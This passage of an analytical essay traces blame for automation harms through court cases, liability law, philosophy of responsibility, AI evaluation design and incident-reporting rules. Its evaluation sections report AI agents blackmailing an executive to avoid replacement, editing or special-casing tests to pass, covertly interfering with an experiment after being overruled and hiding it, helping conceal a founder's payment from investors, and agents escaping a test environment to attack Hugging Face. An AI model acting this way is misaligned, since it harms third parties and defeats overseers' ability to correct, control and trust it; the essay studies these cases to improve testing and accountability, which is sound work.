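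The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, has a similar limit. It sometimes lets a person justify a crime as the lesser evil, but someone who recklessly created the situation cannot use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how far back judges should look when judging a police shooting. In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. As Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill, fired the first of two shots about two seconds later, and killed Barnes. The lower courts looked only at the moment of threat, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life, and did not consider how he came to be there.

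The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Judges must consider all the circumstances of a police shooting, including what happened before the threat arose. Earlier events may count for or against the officer, since they can make a driver's movements look more or less dangerous.

But the Court sent the case back without deciding whether an officer's own role in creating the danger can make a later shooting unreasonable, because the lower courts had not considered that question. Judges must now consider Felix's jump, but the Court did not say how much it should count against him. In *Mendez* (2017), the Court had already rejected a rule that made officers liable for otherwise reasonable force because they had provoked the confrontation through an earlier constitutional violation.

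*Barnes* is about the constitutional limits on police force and does not govern claims against AI developers. But it is a useful warning for anyone who reviews an AI system's final decision. A reviewer who considers earlier events still needs a separate argument about whether they should change the verdict.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury for the first time reached a verdict on a fatal accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly.

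The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving home on a road where Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

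McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at that speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning about them.

Autopilot had also locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and switched Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him. Tesla wrote in its manual that drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let him use it on a two-lane country road.

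Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule before trial that McGee was the sole proximate cause. She refused, because an injury can have several proximate causes if each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, but Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out with certainty to get to a jury.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

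With the same split of fault, the plaintiffs could have received nothing if the victim had been the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and that comparative-fault rules in most states would deny compensation to a driver who was 67% at fault. A company can therefore contribute equally to two crashes but owe damages for only one, depending on whether the victim was the driver.

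In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict. She ruled that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed.

Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that better warnings would have made no difference, because he never read the manual and ignored the alerts he received that night. Business groups supporting the appeal argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the crash would never have happened if McGee had watched the road, that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it, and that jurors with hindsight will punish companies for adding safety features.

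Before trial, the plaintiffs argued that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They said McGee's conduct would relieve Tesla of liability only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre". Their experts said that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. One expert, Alan Moore, argued that Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements.

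The business groups are right that McGee was a but-for cause, but Tesla can also be one. Their point about other cars in 2019 is a good answer to the complaint that the car failed to brake, but a weaker answer to the complaint about where Autopilot would run, because the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise could already be used only on the roads it was designed for.

The plaintiffs' hardest task is proving that such a limit would have prevented this crash. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that no specific study showed that Autopilot users reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. The 23 lockouts are better evidence, because they come from McGee's own driving and suggest that he habitually relied on the system. A driver who has to steer also has a strong reason to look up quickly. Both points make Tesla's contribution plausible, but nobody can measure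 how likely the crash would have been without Autopilot.

The punitive damages may be more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of fault. The plaintiffs won on strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise, argues that such a finding is a poor basis for punishment, which requires serious wrongdoing. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending as of its latest update on 9 July 2026.

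### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and its case relies heavily on foreseeability. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those incidents happened before July, they would strongly support his argument, but later ones could show only that the danger continued.

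OpenAI's own account supports part of the claim, since its staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. Perhaps nobody predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Agents breaking into other people's computers is the kind of harm that isolating a cybersecurity test should prevent.

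California relies partly on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and did not bring an ordinary negligence claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. This part of the case concerns both what OpenAI told people and how it ran the tests, so the state could win it even if the July attack had an unforeseeable cause.

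The other ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonably interfering with rights everyone shares, such as the use of a road. Courts disagree about how far it extends to products and business practices. In *ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes decades earlier despite knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. *ConAgra* helps Bonta, but he would be extending it from a hazard inside people's homes to the risk of future cyberattacks.

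Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Unless the court counts a great many violations, an order about testing and monitoring would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

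OpenAI has responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the reports it published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the attorney general. If other labs had the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than they were, but the danger was also easier to foresee. Following industry practice is not a complete defence in American negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry had not adopted them. California's claims have different legal elements, but a judge may find the same reasoning persuasive. No court has yet tested the allegations.

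### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has taken a different approach to the problem that developers hold most of the evidence. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

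A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's design, its foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. The search for earlier decisions that led to a failure therefore no longer naturally ends at the date of sale.

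Suppose an AI assistant deletes someone's family photographs. The owner has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the owner has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typical of it. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the owner may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

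These rules would help with the gaps in evidence about training. However, disclosure can provide an existing checkpoint or test result, but not a comparison model that nobody trained. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

The directive also differs from the Florida rules on shared fault. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, though the victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate it. Under similar rules, Tesla would have owed the two bystanders in *Benavides* full compensation and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee.

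Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI. The directive compensates only people, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. The OpenAI research model that led the attack was also not on the market. A serious failure during internal testing may therefore fall outside the law that makes it easiest to trace a defect.

### Tracing blame to an earlier self

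Moral philosophers use the word "tracing" in a more specific sense, which applies to cases like that of a driver who is too drunk to see a pedestrian in time to stop. At the moment of the crash, the driver cannot notice the danger and respond to it. That would normally be an excuse, yet nearly everyone blames the driver.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain why in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their view, people are responsible for an act when it comes from their own capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them. Someone who lacks that capacity at the time can still be responsible if they had it earlier and could reasonably be expected to know that what they were doing then might lead to the act. The drunk driver meets this condition because they could have stopped drinking, or arranged another way home, while still sober enough to decide.

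A similar problem arises when the person lacks knowledge. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor does not know the danger because he failed to read the medical journal that described it. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", which leaves a person less able to see that a later act is wrong. The doctor means well when he gives the oxygen, so it is hard to say whether he deserves blame for blinding the baby or only for not reading the journal.

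Whether blame belongs only to the earlier neglect affects how much luck matters. Two doctors may both fail to read the same journal, but only one may later treat a premature baby and injure the baby as a result. If blame belongs only to the neglect, the doctors are equally blameworthy. People who think the doctor who injured a patient deserves more blame must accept that chance can make someone more blameworthy.

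Smith's distinction helps assess blame for the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July. If a leader did not know about the agents' message board because they had built or tolerated a reporting system that kept such news from reaching the top, that earlier choice could deserve blame. Someone who knew nothing of the board and had no say over reporting would have a much better excuse.

Manuel Vargas objects in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. His best-known example is Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. The plan works, and he stays a jerk. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly without noticing anything wrong. We want to blame Jeff, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen this. If tracing requires foresight, then either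 it fails to explain Jeff's responsibility or he is less responsible than he seems.

In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Vargas describes the harm too precisely. Young Jeff could not foresee those layoffs, but he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. They also argue that some of Vargas's cases do not need tracing. If the adult Jeff can still recognise that he is hurting people and stop, he is responsible for what he does now.

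This is a good reply about Jeff, but it doesn't settle how general the description can be. Almost any choice might foreseeably lead to something bad, so a very general description would make people responsible for almost any bad result of their choices. A sensible requirement is that the person could have foreseen a danger specific enough to act on. Before July 2026, "agents may get out of the test and interfere with other computers" was specific enough to justify better isolation and monitoring. But when OpenAI rewarded a playful personality, "the model may develop odd habits" gave its staff little reason to look for goblins.

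Tracing in this strict sense connects two acts by the same person, so it applies most directly to the people in the chain. A supervisor who agrees to watch 50 agents at once, knowing this is too many, may be to blame for missing an alarm that no one in that position could have caught. When a model does harm, strict tracing does not lead back to the developer who trained it, because the model and the developer are different. The developer's responsibility depends on the ordinary question of what they knowingly or carelessly released.

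### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it follows, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does. The machine is not responsible either, so perhaps nobody is. Jiang and Naumov describe a different gap, which arises when no single person could have guaranteed that the harm was prevented, even if everyone could predict it.

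Matthias identifies a real difficulty, but unpredictable behaviour is not a complete excuse. People who release a system they cannot predict know this about it, and they can restrict its permissions, monitor it or delay its release. A zookeeper does not need to know whom a tiger will attack to be responsible for leaving the gate open. The responsibility gap is more convincing when the developer took reasonable precautions and the system still failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. There may then be no one to blame, although the law can still make somebody pay through strict liability.

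Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame someone anyway, and blame the wrong person. Porter and colleagues take the phrase "moral crumple zone" from her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She points out that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by shifting blame to the nearest human.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on their mistakes, although long reliance on automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Elish's cases show how operators come to be blamed in this way, but they don't show how common it is. The Tempe prosecution fits her pattern, because only the operator faced charges. *Benavides* fits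 it less well, because the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but imposed punitive damages only on the company.

### Whether upstream blame excuses the last actor

Some people have the opposite worry, that tracing a harm to an earlier design choice will excuse the person who acted last. Comparative fault makes this easy to imagine, because each percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to Tesla reduces McGee's share.

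Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person's moral responsibility does not shrink merely because others share it. If two people each knowingly leave a gate open, learning about one does not make the other less blameworthy. But people do not always judge this way. Carro and Lagnado found that mentioning a developer lowered participants' ratings of the user.

An earlier decision should reduce the last person's blame if it took away their ability to act well. A supervisor who gets one second to stop an agent has a good excuse, and so does one whose screen hides what the agent is doing. McGee's excuse is weaker. Autopilot may have encouraged him to look away, but he knew that stopping at the junction was his job, and he could have left the phone on the floor.

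The same distinction applies to people inside a company. OpenAI's on-call staff did not design the rewards or the test environment, but in June they advised that the run could continue. If they had the authority and information to stop it, the earlier design mistakes do not excuse that advice. If their rules or workload left them no real chance to understand the alert, more of the blame belongs to whoever set those conditions.

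## What evaluations measure beyond the final choice

Suppose a tester compares two automated cars on the street with the parked vans. One drives past at 20 m/s, meets the child and swerves skilfully. The other slows to 10 m/s and stops in time. On a test of the whole street, the second car clearly does better. If the test begins when the child appears, with both cars already at 20 m/s, the second car loses that advantage, and the first may even score higher for its swerve. Scoring only the last action therefore doesn't show whether the system's earlier driving led to the dilemma or the tester set it up.

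### Driverless-car dilemmas

The best-known dilemmas of this kind come from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car about to crash, often because its brakes had failed, and chose between letting it stay on course, which would kill one group, and making it swerve, which would kill another. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

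The researchers varied many factors at once, which let them estimate the effect of each. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. They also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

These results describe public opinion, since no cars were tested. They also depend on the format of the questions. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) used a revised format and concluded that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the forced choice.

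The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues object in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that such dilemmas are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) summarises their argument that dilemmas are unlikely on real roads, hard for a car to detect, and hard to respond to reliably. Competent driving mostly means avoiding them, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had argued earlier in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (2015). He advised driving carefully enough that such situations do not arise or can be made less serious, for example by stopping quickly. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* proposes testing a car's common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road.

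The Moral Machine's creators accept much of this in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), including that their scenarios assume a car going too fast near a crossing, with failing brakes and pedestrians who do not move. They reply that even one such crash could badly damage public trust, and that similar but less dramatic choices arise constantly, such as how much room a car gives a lorry on one side and a cyclist on the other. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two driving programs could each cut the total to 20 deaths but distribute them very differently: 15 passengers and five cyclists under the first, and one passenger and 19 cyclists under the second.

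This is a good reason to care about how cars distribute risk, but also to look beyond the final choice. Long before any crash, engineers decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist, and the effects of that decision show up only over many journeys.

The philosopher Geoff Keeling offers another defence in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). In one case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, killing the rider. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do this. Most people would reject that, so the case shows that something else matters too, even if the case never occurs in practice. Keeling is right that invented cases can test moral principles. But he accepts that they will not make cars better at avoiding harm, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022)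 argues against using them as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars facing a crash should brake by default instead of swerving. If every car did that, much of the difference between a good car and a bad one would come from how fast it was going and how early it detected the danger, and a test that starts at the last moment measures neither.

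### Tests that close off the alternatives

Tests of language models can also start late. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a 2025 test in which the company had 16 models manage email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the model had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that a new executive, Kyle, planned to replace it that day with a model with different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

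The researchers then made blackmail look like the only way to succeed. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

Unlike the car in a Moral Machine scenario, the model could avoid causing harm by accepting its replacement. The test therefore measured what models do when avoiding harm means failing at their goal.

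The researchers also varied the sources of pressure. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. With only the threat, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 stopped almost entirely. These results are good evidence that the set-up caused the behaviour and that the same set-up affects models differently. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail from 96% to 37% of runs, so the instruction helped but was not a reliable safeguard.

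Critics made a more damaging argument about how the set-up drove the result. They argued that the story was full of convenient details that made sense only if the model was supposed to use them, so a model trained to continue text plausibly might just be playing its part. They also complained that nobody had explained what real situation the test represented. Anthropic's own account supports some of this criticism, since it says the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

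The researchers reply that they wanted to show that such failures can happen, and never claimed that they were common. Developers train models not to blackmail people even in unrealistic situations, so a model that blackmails someone in such a situation shows a gap in that training. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* also defends this kind of test. The reply justifies running the test, but the 96% figure is still not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone at a real company. A tester could find out how much the closed-off alternatives mattered by letting the model reach the board and seeing how often it still chose blackmail.

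According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but the researchers searched for other failures and found some. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent had objected to an experiment on another AI model. Its manager overruled it and restricted where it could post. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

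Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and none of the other ten models did. Most models sometimes interfered openly, for example by pausing the experiment and telling the team.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures, partly because they developed the scenario using only some of the models. The samples are also small. If a model never does something in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

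### Impossible tasks and safe exits

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what coding agents do when they cannot succeed honestly. They took ordinary programming tasks, each with a written description and automatic tests, and changed the tests to contradict the description. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5. In another, they added a second test that required a different answer from the first. They told the agents that the description took priority, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating.

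The benchmark has 349 tasks based on real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems, each in both versions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software tasks in which one answer had been changed, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding short problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or created an object that compared as equal to anything.

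Agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating. Cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests.

On the software tasks, however, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under similarly strict instructions when the tests contradicted each other. The agents had been told to stop, but the software around them kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to try again. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. That model usually cheated by editing the tests, so making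 them read-only was more effective.

A tester also needs to score how the agent ends the task, because only a report of the contradiction gives the developer a useful warning. A low cheating rate could mean that the agent made such a report, that it kept trying honestly and failed, or that it was not skilled enough to cheat.

If developers use the score to train or choose models, it also affects which behaviour they encourage. Suppose an agent thinks its task has probability p of being impossible, and has an 80% chance of solving it if it is possible. A test awards one point for a solution, one for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and nothing otherwise. An honest attempt earns 0.8 × (1 − p) on average, while a report earns p, so reporting is better when p is above about 44%. If a correct report earns nothing, as with the 198 unsolved tasks in OpenAI's tests, reporting is never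 better than trying.

An agent that cheats successfully still gets a full point, so the tester has to detect cheating and mark it down. The test should also include solvable tasks, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by calling everything impossible. Zhong and colleagues found that giving agents the option to call a task impossible reduced performance on the original tasks only slightly.

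### Finding the design choice that matters

ImpossibleBench suggests a general way to find upstream causes. The tester changes one design choice, runs the same tasks many times with and without the change, and compares the rates of harm. The choice could be the system prompt, the agent's permissions, its option to exit the task, its monitoring or the training checkpoint. The tester should also change some choices together, because two choices may be dangerous only in combination.

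For example, a company asks an agent to free 100 GB on a server by deleting temporary files, but there are only 60 GB of them. In some runs, the agent can end the task by reporting this. In others, it has no such exit. Its permissions either cover only temporary files or let it delete anything. A tester runs each combination 200 times and counts how often the agent deletes customers' data:

| | Narrow permission | Broad permission |
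|---|---|---|
| Exit available | 1% | 3% |
| No exit | 2% | 40% |

Removing the exit from the safest version raises the rate of harm by one percentage point, and broadening the permission raises it by two. If the effects added up, making both changes would produce harm in 4% of runs. The actual figure is 40%, so the interaction accounts for the other 36 points. With 200 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is about 28 to 44 points, so the interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

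A tester who started from the safest version and changed one thing at a time would have concluded that neither removing the exit nor broadening the permission mattered much. But in the version that caused the harm, restoring the exit cuts harm by 37 points, and narrowing the permission cuts it by 38. Either repair would prevent nearly all the harm, so it makes little sense to argue over which choice was the real cause.

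The tester should count attempts as well as harm. Suppose that, without an exit, the agent tries to delete customers' data in about 40% of runs whether its permission is narrow or broad, but the narrow permission usually blocks the deletion. The missing exit makes the agent more likely to try, and the broad permission lets more of its attempts succeed. If the company only narrowed the permission, the agent would keep trying and might find a way around the block.

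OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together in its test after the July 2026 incident. Testing each change separately would have shown whether either one was enough to produce the hundredfold drop.

Monitoring needs particular care because a monitor may stop an agent, or telling the agent about the monitor may make it behave better. Testers can separate these effects by varying whether the monitor is on and, independently, whether the agent is told about it. Comparing training checkpoints is harder still, because two checkpoints differ in everything the model learned between them.

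### Scoring the whole run

Comparing rates shows which design choices make harm more common, but a tester has to score an agent's whole trajectory to see how the harm comes about. The last action alone can be misleading. In one of Lynch and colleagues' fictional cases, GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of Marcus, a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds.

| Marcus's request | What GPT-5.5 did |
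|---|---|
| Tell investors they will share $180,000 | Checked their names and sent the notices |
| Answer an investor who questions the figure | Drafted a reply that left out the payment, although the records showed it |
| Tidy the list of assets | Removed the line that showed the payment |
| Rewrite board minutes to suggest approval | Refused |

A test that scored only the last action would give GPT-5.5 full marks for refusing to falsify the minutes, even though it had already helped to mislead 11 investors and altered the evidence. Such a test would also overlook Gemini's secret interference. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini finally admitted what it had done, but only after its manager asked direct questions.

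A better score would cover at least three aspects of the run. The first is whether the agent kept safe options open, for example by confirming the $180,000 figure before sending notices it could not take back. The second is how long the agent took to react after reading something that should have worried it. The records included a lawyer's instruction not to notify investors until she had approved the figure, so a tester could count the agent's actions between reading that instruction and raising a concern. The third is whether the agent asked for help from someone who could respond before it took an irreversible step.

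An agent can notice a problem and still handle it badly. In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 recognised the suspicious payment, passed information from Marcus's files to the lawyer, and warned investors after Marcus had told it to stop. People may disagree about whether that was better than helping Marcus. A single combined score would hide this disagreement, so testers should report secret actions, open interference, refusals and requests for help separately, much as Lynch and colleagues did in the research-agent scenario.

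An agent could score well by asking for permission at every step, but it would be nearly useless. Testers therefore need to include ordinary tasks alongside the risky ones and count how often the agent interrupts unnecessarily.

### Costs and models that recognise the test

These tests require many runs. Five design choices with two settings each give 32 combinations, or 6,400 runs at 200 runs per combination. Testers can reduce the total by running a carefully chosen subset of combinations, but they then cannot separate some interactions. Detecting rare harms takes far more runs. If an agent does no harm in 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate of harm is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 10,000 incidents in a million runs.

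Reading the trajectories is extra work, so testers often use another language model as the judge. These judges make mistakes. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software tasks. They missed some cases because the agent called a change "backward compatibility" when it contradicted the task. People need to check a sample of the results, as they do with the judges that search logs for a decisive error.

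A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Tests could therefore underestimate the danger. But the researchers did not control what the model concluded, and its written reasoning may not show what it had recognised, so the comparison does not prove that suspecting a test made the model blackmail less often.

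In Lynch and colleagues' research-agent scenario, Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show a difference, but they provide no evidence that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better.

An agent that recognises a test can also distort a comparison between designs. Removing the agent's exit may make a scenario look more artificial. If the agent then suspects a test more often and behaves better, the tester will underestimate the danger of removing the exit in real use. Testers should report how often the agent mentioned a test under each design, although an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also make the test look more like the agent's normal work, with realistic files, routine requests and colleagues who answer messages. A scenario where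 nobody can be reached and only one plan will work is easier to recognise as a test.

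## What an incident report should record

Testers can compare design choices by running the system as often as they like. After a real incident, an investigator depends on what the company recorded and what it is willing or obliged to hand over. If those records cover only the incident itself, the investigator will probably trace the failure no further back than the final decision.

### What the rules require

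As of December 2026, the main reporting rules differ in how quickly companies must report and in whether they must explain the causes:

| Rule | Deadline for first report | Does it cover upstream decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days at most, less for the worst cases | Partly: the company must investigate after reporting |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Partly: the code of practice includes a root-cause analysis |
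| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | None; voluntary | Hardly: it mainly describes the event |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It covers incidents in which a system "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, so it would include a case where a system misreads a scan and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result. The company must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. This protects the evidence an investigator would need to rerun the system.

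The duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it may cover almost nothing because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules but not Article 73. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* as amended, the postponed rules start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

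The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) leaves the most powerful general-purpose models, which many agents run on, to a separate article that has applied since August 2025. Their developers must report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Its third draft, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs. The final code kept the root-cause analysis. In that analysis, a company could name a faulty reward as a contributing factor without saying who approved it or what they knew.

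California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer must give the state the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The last item comes closest to covering earlier design choices. Much of the law's definition of an incident depends on death or injury, so developers might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires a similar summary.

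The European Commission wants its reporting to align with the framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The framework has 29 criteria, seven of which are compulsory. The criteria help governments count and compare incidents, but they mostly describe the harm and the kind of system involved.

Short first reports are sensible because nobody can find the root cause of an agent's behaviour in 72 hours. The weakness of California's law is that a developer may file a fuller report later but doesn't have to.

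### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent's failure into three types and identify the records needed to test for each:

| Type of cause | Examples | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System: the same in every use | Faulty reward, system prompt or scaffolding | Design documents, change logs, exact model version |
| Contextual: specific to the task or surroundings | Vague request, excessive permissions, hidden instructions in an email | User's prompt, information the agent received, state of its tools |
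| Cognitive: a flaw in how the agent handled the task | Overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly, carrying out an action wrongly | Written reasoning, outputs and actions |

"Cognitive" here refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In one example, a customer-service agent normally looks up a shopper's past orders. When it reaches a limit on the number of requests, it can't see the orders and gives generic advice. Someone who reads only the conversation might blame the agent's judgement. The tool's error log would show that the agent had reached a limit somebody had set.

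Every incident report should include the exact model version, the tools the agent had, what those tools allowed it to do, and a log with private details removed. Developers should keep the complete logs and a list of changes to each version in case investigators need them. For serious incidents, developers should also be ready to give investigators secure access to the model.

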